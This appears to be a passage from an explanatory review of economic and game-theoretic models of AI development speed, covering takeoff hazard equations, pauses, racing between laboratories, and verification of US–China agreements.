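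As in Jones's Russian roulette model, step risk in this equation depends on the distance covered and not on the speed. Without any safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard over the takeoff is

H = ∫ h(F)/F′ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Slowing down increases the accumulated state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that the state risk is 0.02 a month and the next tenth of the capability scale carries a step risk of 0.03. Covering that distance in one month gives a total hazard of H = 0.05, and taking two months gives 0.07. On this stretch alone, the slower route is safer only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to reduce the average hazard by more than 29 percent.

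Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The example starts with AI that fully automates software engineering (F = 0) and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task (F = 1). At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, meaning that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers are judgements rather than measurements. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for such risks.

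The productivity of safety research is even harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project judged that strict outside assessment and a legal limit on risk could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats this as equivalent to a one-year pause at the start and works backwards. A 75 percent risk corresponds to H = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. To match the 40 percent figure, a month of safety research at the usual level has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After twelve months, 35.6 percent of it remains, and the wait itself adds 0.018:

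H = 0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 ≈ 0.511

Probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−0.511) ≈ 40 percent

The wait adds little because the first model in the scenario is fairly safe. About three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, when capability rises fastest and the models are most dangerous.

### Learning first, then repeating the same path

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the hazard in any month and a deadline for reaching each level of capability. In the scenario, the ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline allows a delay of 12 months, based on the assumption that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

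Without safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling. The shortest time in which research could bring it down is

Safety knowledge needed = ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05

Fastest possible learning ≈ 0.236 a month

Minimum time = 4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan estimates, the minimum time exceeds 30 months and no policy can satisfy both promises. Giving safety research twenty times its usual share of compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

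One way the laboratory can keep both promises is to do safety research first and then repeat its original development path. For a year, it stops improving capabilities and puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, so it has four times as much at the end of the year. The laboratory can then repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because an eighth of the larger stock is as many chips as half of the original one. Each new model arrives exactly a year late, and the other seven-eighths of the compute goes to safety.

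| Period | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–12 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Months 12–30 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| After month 30 | 50% | 5% | 45% |

This works as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as estimated. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If research is as productive as estimated, the risk falls to 2 percent.

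The 13 percent figure understates the policy's drawbacks, because customers get nothing for the first two and a half years. The five-year loss is small only because services at full speed grow so quickly that most of their value comes near the end of the five years. A company without customers would also struggle to pay for new chips, but in the model its compute keeps growing anyway. With a 36-month takeoff, the loss rises to 43 percent.

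Better evidence about safety research would reduce the services that customers lose because of the promises. If a regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan estimates, the laboratory could learn for only 7.5 months and then keep serving customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

The policy also depends on early lessons applying to later models. If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end of the takeoff, safety research must be slightly more productive than estimated for the laboratory to keep both promises. This is a serious weakness because the experiments described earlier show that safe behaviour can disappear after small updates.

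### When slowing down adds risk

If safety research produces nothing, S stays at zero and the slower laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, Gan calculates that if regulators cut capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18 and the risk of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 80 percent.

A 21-month waiting period before laboratories may use a new model for AI research raises the risk more, to about 92 percent. It slows development most near the end of the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous. The delay could still help if safety research worked, so the danger is in requiring it without knowing whether the research works.

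A risk ceiling can also disappoint. It limits the hazard in each month, but a laboratory that stays at the limit for 30 months reaches

H = 30 × 0.0492 ≈ 1.48

Probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−1.48) ≈ 77 percent

The learn-first policy does much better than this because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the takeoff. Gan suggests that limiting total hazard would restrict the overall risk directly.

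However, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, provided the laboratory goes back to using half its compute for research. The resulting overhang lets the laboratory pass through the dangerous levels faster, which lowers the risk because the equation adds no extra risk for moving faster. If the risk of each step rises more than in proportion to speed, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, the same catch-up could make the pause harmful.

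### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom favours a pause once AGI exists, whereas in Gan's main scenario the best time to pause is the very start of the takeoff. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how AI is used during the pause. Bostrom's model keeps the finished system out of full use while researchers study it. In Gan's, laboratories keep running their best model, so a late pause means longer exposure to a dangerous one.

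Gan measures the value of an extra month as the future hazard that the research removes, minus the hazard of standing still:

Value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the current model's monthly hazard. At the start of the takeoff, with research at its usual level, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. The value falls as the models become more dangerous and less of the takeoff remains to protect, and it turns negative just before month 16.

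A late pause becomes more attractive if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, or if early lessons become outdated. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause that shifts compute from capability research to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
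|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Only the combination makes waiting clearly worthwhile, and even then waiting lowers the risk by just 3 percentage points. Month 9 is also well before the most dangerous part of the takeoff. A larger jump in productivity would strengthen the case for a later start, so the disagreement depends partly on how much more researchers can learn from a finished AGI than from earlier models. Starting early does little harm if the difference is modest, but starting too late can be disastrous because a pause can't undo a catastrophe.

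### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

All these models assume that somebody knows how dangerous each level of capability is, or at least how likely each degree of danger is. A regulator may instead have to learn this from a developer that knows more and has reasons to take risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this problem in *Technology Speed Limits*. People can learn about a technology by expanding it and observing the results, or by waiting while researchers study it at its present scale. Expanding it may cause irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

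The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a developer may expand the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster after good news and may stop raising it after bad news. Below the cap, the developer chooses its own speed without penalty.

An invented example shows why a cap suits a developer that takes too many risks. Suppose a new system would bring benefits worth 10 if it is safe and harm worth 20 if it is dangerous, but the developer would bear only half the harm. With a 60 percent chance that the system is safe, the expected values are

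For society: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

For the developer: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2

The developer would release the system, although society would be better off if it didn't. If a year of study would show whether the system is safe, a cap that prevents release until the study is finished gives society an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, ignoring any losses from the delay.

Now suppose the developer privately learns that the chance of safety is only 30 percent. Its expected value from release falls to −4, so it holds back even if the cap allows release. Society's expected value is −11, so holding back is better for society too. The regulator therefore has no reason to push a developer that goes slower than the cap allows.

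Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right adaptive limit gives society the best worst-case result across the range of private information and risk preferences that the model allows the developer to have. A tax could also slow the developer, but setting it correctly would require knowing more about the developer's gains and private information.

They also prove that, with finitely many possible technology levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to replace. This matters because a developer that expects the rules to change may speed up or hold back to influence them.

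The same results hold if waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe, even if harms become harder to fix as the technology expands. But the model has only one developer, and a regulator who can see exactly how far that developer has gone and stop it from going further. The proofs also don't establish how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which haven't caused significant harm.

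## Models of racing between developers

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit applies to a single developer, but several companies are building powerful AI at once. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post, the usual explanation for why people are still building superintelligence despite its risks is that if we don't, somebody else will. Whether that is a good reason to rush depends largely on how much danger one more developer adds.

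### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a single winner. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

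Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has raised the risk of disaster by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each gives less weight to the danger of its own AI and takes fewer precautions.

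The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the 60 percent to 20 percent. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. A leader that is barely ahead gives up nearly all its precautions, while one that is ahead by at least e can take every precaution.

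However, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Rivals also compete less if they discover that they are far apart, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that losing is never worse than a disaster, though losing is equally bad when e = 1. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a catastrophe can harm a developer more than a safe victory would benefit it, so the developer may prefer to pause even if that means giving up a chance to win.

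### Two developers and a button

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer reduces the problem to two developers who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer gains 1 by launching but causes expected damage r to both. If the risks add up, two launches cause each developer expected damage of 2r. The table shows one developer's payoff, and the game is the same from the rival's side.

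| Rival | Developer | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | Launches | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Launches | Holds back | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Holds back | Launches | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, launching changes a developer's payoff by 1 − r. When r is 1/4, both launch and both are better off than if neither had. When r is 3/4, both still launch, but each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had launched. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each developer does better by launching whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. When r is 3/2, launching lowers a developer's own payoff, so both hold back without any agreement. The Prisoner's Dilemma arises only if r is between 1/2 and 1.

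Now suppose that a single launch carries all the risk, perhaps because self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does. A second launch then adds no danger. With r = 3/2, the payoffs are as follows, with the developer's first and the rival's second:

| | Rival launches | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer launches | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| Developer holds back | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

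If the rival holds back, the developer should too, since holding back yields 0 and launching yields −1/2. But if the rival launches, the damage will happen either way, so the developer does better to launch as well and get the benefit. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both launch and one in which neither does.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would risk lighting candles if they lived there alone. But if the house is flammable, one person's candles will burn down the whole building, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles gains no safety by not lighting any.

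It seems crazy that the two would ever light candles, and Conitzer's best explanation is that they got there gradually. For years they lit tiny candles that gave off too little heat to matter, and when the shops suddenly sold only large ones, each still expected the other to keep lighting them. AI developers may likewise have got used to racing while their systems were weak. The earlier arguments for small steps leave out this disadvantage of gradual growth. Harmless steps can establish a habit that is hard to break when the steps become dangerous.

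In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement to hold back needs penalties because each side gains by breaking it. Reassurance may be enough in the candle game, where each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it believes the other will.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about risk. If a second launch adds a fraction f of the first one's risk, launching after a rival changes the developer's payoff by 1 − f × r. When r = 3/2, launching second makes sense only if f is below 2/3. The argument that a rival will launch anyway is therefore weak for a developer whose own system could fail in ways the rival's would not.

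The same reasoning can keep a whole industry racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had dropped out, so each firm may as well stay in and hope to win.

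The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk of disaster. When there are fewer firms than this, extra resources make AGI arrive sooner but lower the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety. Extra resources raise the risk when there are more firms. A limit on compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

### How much faster competing laboratories go

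Developers choose how fast to proceed as well as whether to proceed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the hazard equation described earlier. In the model, each of three laboratories chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research and devotes 5 percent to safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

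Each laboratory weighs the cost of another month's delay against the fall in cumulative hazard, H. Under a common rule all three arrive together, so a delay costs them only the wait for their profits. They accept an extra month if it lowers H by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, and a delay also worsens its odds against two rivals. It therefore demands a much larger fall:

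3 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.5 = 0.0825

A month's head start raises a laboratory's odds against each rival by roughly 7.5% (the 0.075), and the prize makes up half of the total value (the 0.5). A racing laboratory therefore needs 33 times as much benefit as the industry would to accept a month's delay.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
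| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If all three laboratories also had to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety research, the risk under a common rule would fall to about 4 percent. Without a limit on speed, the same requirement would lower the racing risk only to 54 percent, because the laboratories would respond by racing harder.

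Restraint by one laboratory alone achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that the common rule does. If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The restrained laboratory would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would probably not last.

These results depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. Gan kept the 18 months and the 75 percent from the earlier scenario, assumed that racing laboratories devote half their compute to capability research, and then set the reward for a head start at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore estimates how much the same laboratories would slow down if they decided together, but it can't show that competition produces an 18-month takeoff.

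The 69-month takeoff is also hard to imagine in practice. With 0.06 percent of compute going to capability research, development nearly stops at first. It eventually finishes because compute keeps doubling every six months, a total increase of about 2,900-fold. Investors might not pay for so many chips if the models hardly improved.

Other assumptions can shrink the gap between racing and cooperation, or break the calculation:

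- If safety research produces nothing, delay only adds exposure, and laboratories under a common rule would not slow down either.
- If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69.
- If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the laboratories' impatience for profits is enough to push them past the assumed speed, even without a prize for arriving first. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers fall in this range.
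- If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no reward for a head start makes half of compute the best choice, so the model can't reproduce the assumed race. With the original reward, laboratories would race even harder, and a common rule would lower the risk by about as much as before.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the cooperative pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

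### What developers can see of their rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't respond to what others do. If developers can watch one another over time, that information may make restraint easier.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that each decide when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If the firms take too long to learn that the other has stopped, they may race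 until a disaster occurs.

Trust matters too. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic that never stops, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety advances at a constant speed g, where 1 is the fastest that firms can develop AI. A disaster can happen only while the most capable model is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, and suppose that the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Compared with keeping pace with safety, racing raises the growth rate of a firm's profits by

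(1 − g) × (α − β) = 0.5 if both race

(1 − g) × α = 1 if it races alone

If the hazard is below 0.5, the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger even when both firms race, so restraint cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in the candle game. Above 1, restraint is still stable but constant racing is not. Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds, because firms give up less by keeping pace with safety.

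Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival releases them, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone can respond. With a lag of six months and g = 1/2, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. At moderate hazards, firms can sustain restraint only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their unreleased models. Transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since mutual racing can remain stable even with full transparency. Firms must also agree on how far safety has advanced. In the model, they are assumed to know this already.

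When a laboratory warns the public about a dangerous capability, defenders can prepare, but rivals also learn that the laboratory may be ahead and may speed up in response. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this trade-off and finds that laboratories with the most valuable leads have the strongest reason to stay silent. Paying laboratories to report dangers would bring more warnings but could also make rivals more likely to speed up after each one. Letting laboratories send some warnings confidentially to a smaller group could reduce that response.

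### A fast and careful leader

If nobody can stop the race, a careful developer might make it safer by winning. A large enough lead removes the pressure on the leader to cut precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It may also discourage the follower from using a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

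A lead can also give a developer time to pause. Fudenberg and Koh find that the leader's best plan is sometimes to race somewhat past the safe level, then stop while safety and the rival developer catch up. This resembles Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it fully.

Suppose two developers would both reach a dangerous capability in 24 months, and the more careful one speeds up by 20 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration.

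| Rival's response | Careful developer arrives | Rival arrives | Lead available for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old speed | Month 20 | Month 24 | 4 months |
| Speeds up by 10% | Month 20 | Month 21.8 | 1.8 months |
| Speeds up by 20% | Month 20 | Month 20 | None |

If the rival doesn't react, the careful developer loses four months of preparation but gains four months to study the dangerous system itself. This is worthwhile if safety research is productive enough at that point to outweigh the danger of having the system. If the rival matches the new speed, everyone loses four months of preparation and gains nothing.

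Rivals sometimes react to signs of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead.

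The experiment suggests that a leader may have room to be cautious while its lead makes the follower reckless. But the evidence is weak. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed, and they found these patterns only afterwards. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

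The models disagree about how rivals respond to caution. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can slow its competitors by credibly committing to go slowly. In Gan's main scenario, a small change in one laboratory's speed has almost no effect on the others, and if the prize were smaller, the others would speed up when that laboratory slowed down. A developer that says it has to race because its rivals would ignore its restraint may be right, but that depends on the particular rivals.

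A lead large enough to end the race would also concentrate power. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* warns that whoever first controls an AI able to dominate militarily or economically would threaten everyone else, even without meaning harm, because they might lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to catch up or interfere, however careful the leader was. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which developer is careful, and if each of three laboratories believes it should win, all three will hurry.

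The leader may not pause when the time comes, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if safety is too far behind, the leader is better off racing forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth. A developer that hurries now so it can pause later may therefore get so far ahead of safety that pausing is no longer in its interest.

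## Agreements between rival states

A government that slows its AI companies faces the same problem as a company that slows down alone, because a foreign rival may keep going. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies the earlier hazard equation to two countries and asks how long the leader can wait and whether both can wait together.

### How long one country can wait

The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

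T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

Here δ is the monthly rate at which learning closes the gap. When the leader stops, the follower gains u times as much from learning as from its own research. For a follower six months behind, Gan's inputs imply a δ of about 0.132 and a u of 3.9:

T = (1/0.132) × ln 4.9 ≈ 12 months

The follower needs 12 months to cover a six-month lead because about 80 percent of its progress came from learning from the leader, and once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn. Gan's full model, which lets research speed up over time, also gives 12 months under its settings.

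The leader could therefore stop for up to a year. It could also slow down for longer, but not by as much as would suit its own companies. Under the common rule described earlier, which allots 0.06 percent of compute to capability research, the foreign follower would overtake the leader's companies after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the takeoff ends, the leader would have to keep that share at about 0.85 percent.

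| Policy | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first column applies if whoever finishes first can make the rival's programme safe or stop it. If they can't, even a two-year joint pause leaves a very high risk, mostly because the follower does less safety research. In the first column, a 12-month joint pause leaves a risk of 27 percent, barely lower than when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer.

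Some domestic rules increase global risk when a rival is racing. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent when there is no rival, but it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent when there is one. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems. A waiting period raises the global risk to 87 percent for the same reason.

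### Why a joint pause weakens with time

In a joint pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding chips. As in Gan's earlier model, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. After two years, each country has 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. Because of this overhang, a follower that secretly restarted then would catch the leader in 5.74 months instead of 12, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond.

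Each country therefore has to decide whether to cheat. Gan assigns these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It restarts secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the rival restarts too and both end up racing. With a probability q of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay if

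q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, so q ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32 percent

Inspectors have to achieve this within the catch-up time. When that time halves, they need to monitor twice as intensively, which costs twice as much. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
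| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

The agreement lasts longer if it also requires both countries to do the same safety research and inspectors verify it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up.

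Other changes shorten the agreement or prevent it:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and assumed the rate of compute growth. The AI Futures Project estimated the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time by judgement. Gan also assumed that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks as well, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The general result is more reliable than any of these dates, because catch-up time falls whenever compute keeps growing during a pause.

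The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself, perhaps because a temporary lead has military uses. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start and goes undetected overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff first after its scheduled restart. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive only on average. A country that cheats anyway escapes detection 68 percent of the time, a risk that a cautious government might not accept.

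The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan's payoffs assume a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race. At the 80 percent risk from the simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even after catching the follower cheating, so inspections don't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation can hold only until month 10.4.

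### Testing Plan A's five-year pause

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes a much longer pause as part of its Plan A. In this scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers publish their research.

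*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter alternative, known as Plan S, which would limit training and research to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for negotiating one of these plans because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If China refused, Lifland thinks the United States should develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

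Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation can hold in Gan's main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 1,000-fold during the pause, and the catch-up time at month 54 would be only about a month and a half under Gan's equations.

However, Plan A would also restrict which chips a cheater could use. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Suppose inspectors could reliably prevent secret research there, leaving a cheater with 1 percent of its compute. In Gan's equations, its own research would run at a tenth of the normal speed. Research speed doubles every year as compute grows, so the cheater would need 12 × log₂10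 ≈ 40 months to make up the difference:

18.9 + 40 ≈ 59 months

With everything else unchanged, the agreement could then last almost the whole five years, and a country that cheated later would have no time to catch up before the restart. A country could instead seize its declared data centres openly, but its rival would know at once. Plan A would let the rival destroy chips built since the agreement, either through remote kill switches or because the data centres were in third countries. For example, the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada.

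This calculation favours Plan A in two ways. First, six years of public research before the pause could leave the countries almost equal. Gan finds that when equals pause at the start of the takeoff, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a secret programme needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead. If six months is enough, cooperation can't start. Second, Plan A's pause comes near the end of the takeoff, when the same compute produces research ten times as fast. The five-year pause looks feasible only if inspectors control nearly all the chips, and even then it may leave little time to respond.

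### What inspectors could verify in earlier agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons they could count. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and the START treaty of 1991 added inspections on the ground. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so hiding 60 extra warheads would have added only 1 percent. An American assessment from 1989, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and responding in time. Large arsenals made the last two easier, because a small violation could not decide a war.

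The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every country agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists can measure these chemicals in the air without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The cheating took years to detect, but it gave the cheaters only cheaper materials, such as insulating foam, and no power over other countries. Industry also had substitutes for the banned chemicals, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

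An AI pause would combine some of the hardest features of these cases. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a small laboratory, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a stronger model. A state that cheated successfully might also gain a far bigger advantage than a few extra warheads would give it, and within months. The precedents support agreements to limit things inspectors can count, such as chips, more than promises about research nobody can observe.

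Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify an agreement can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns where missiles are can help to target them. Similarly, an inspector of AI projects might learn where the most important data centres are, or copy a training method.

Gan's model leaves out the danger from openness. If that danger had the same effect as a 75 percent increase in the cost of monitoring, cooperation would be impossible from the first day. Inspection methods that confirm how a country uses its chips without revealing its models or code would therefore be especially valuable.

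### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and warn each other of incidents, but had announced no joint limit on AI development. In November 2024, they had reached a narrower agreement on the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests extending that agreement to other military uses of AI.

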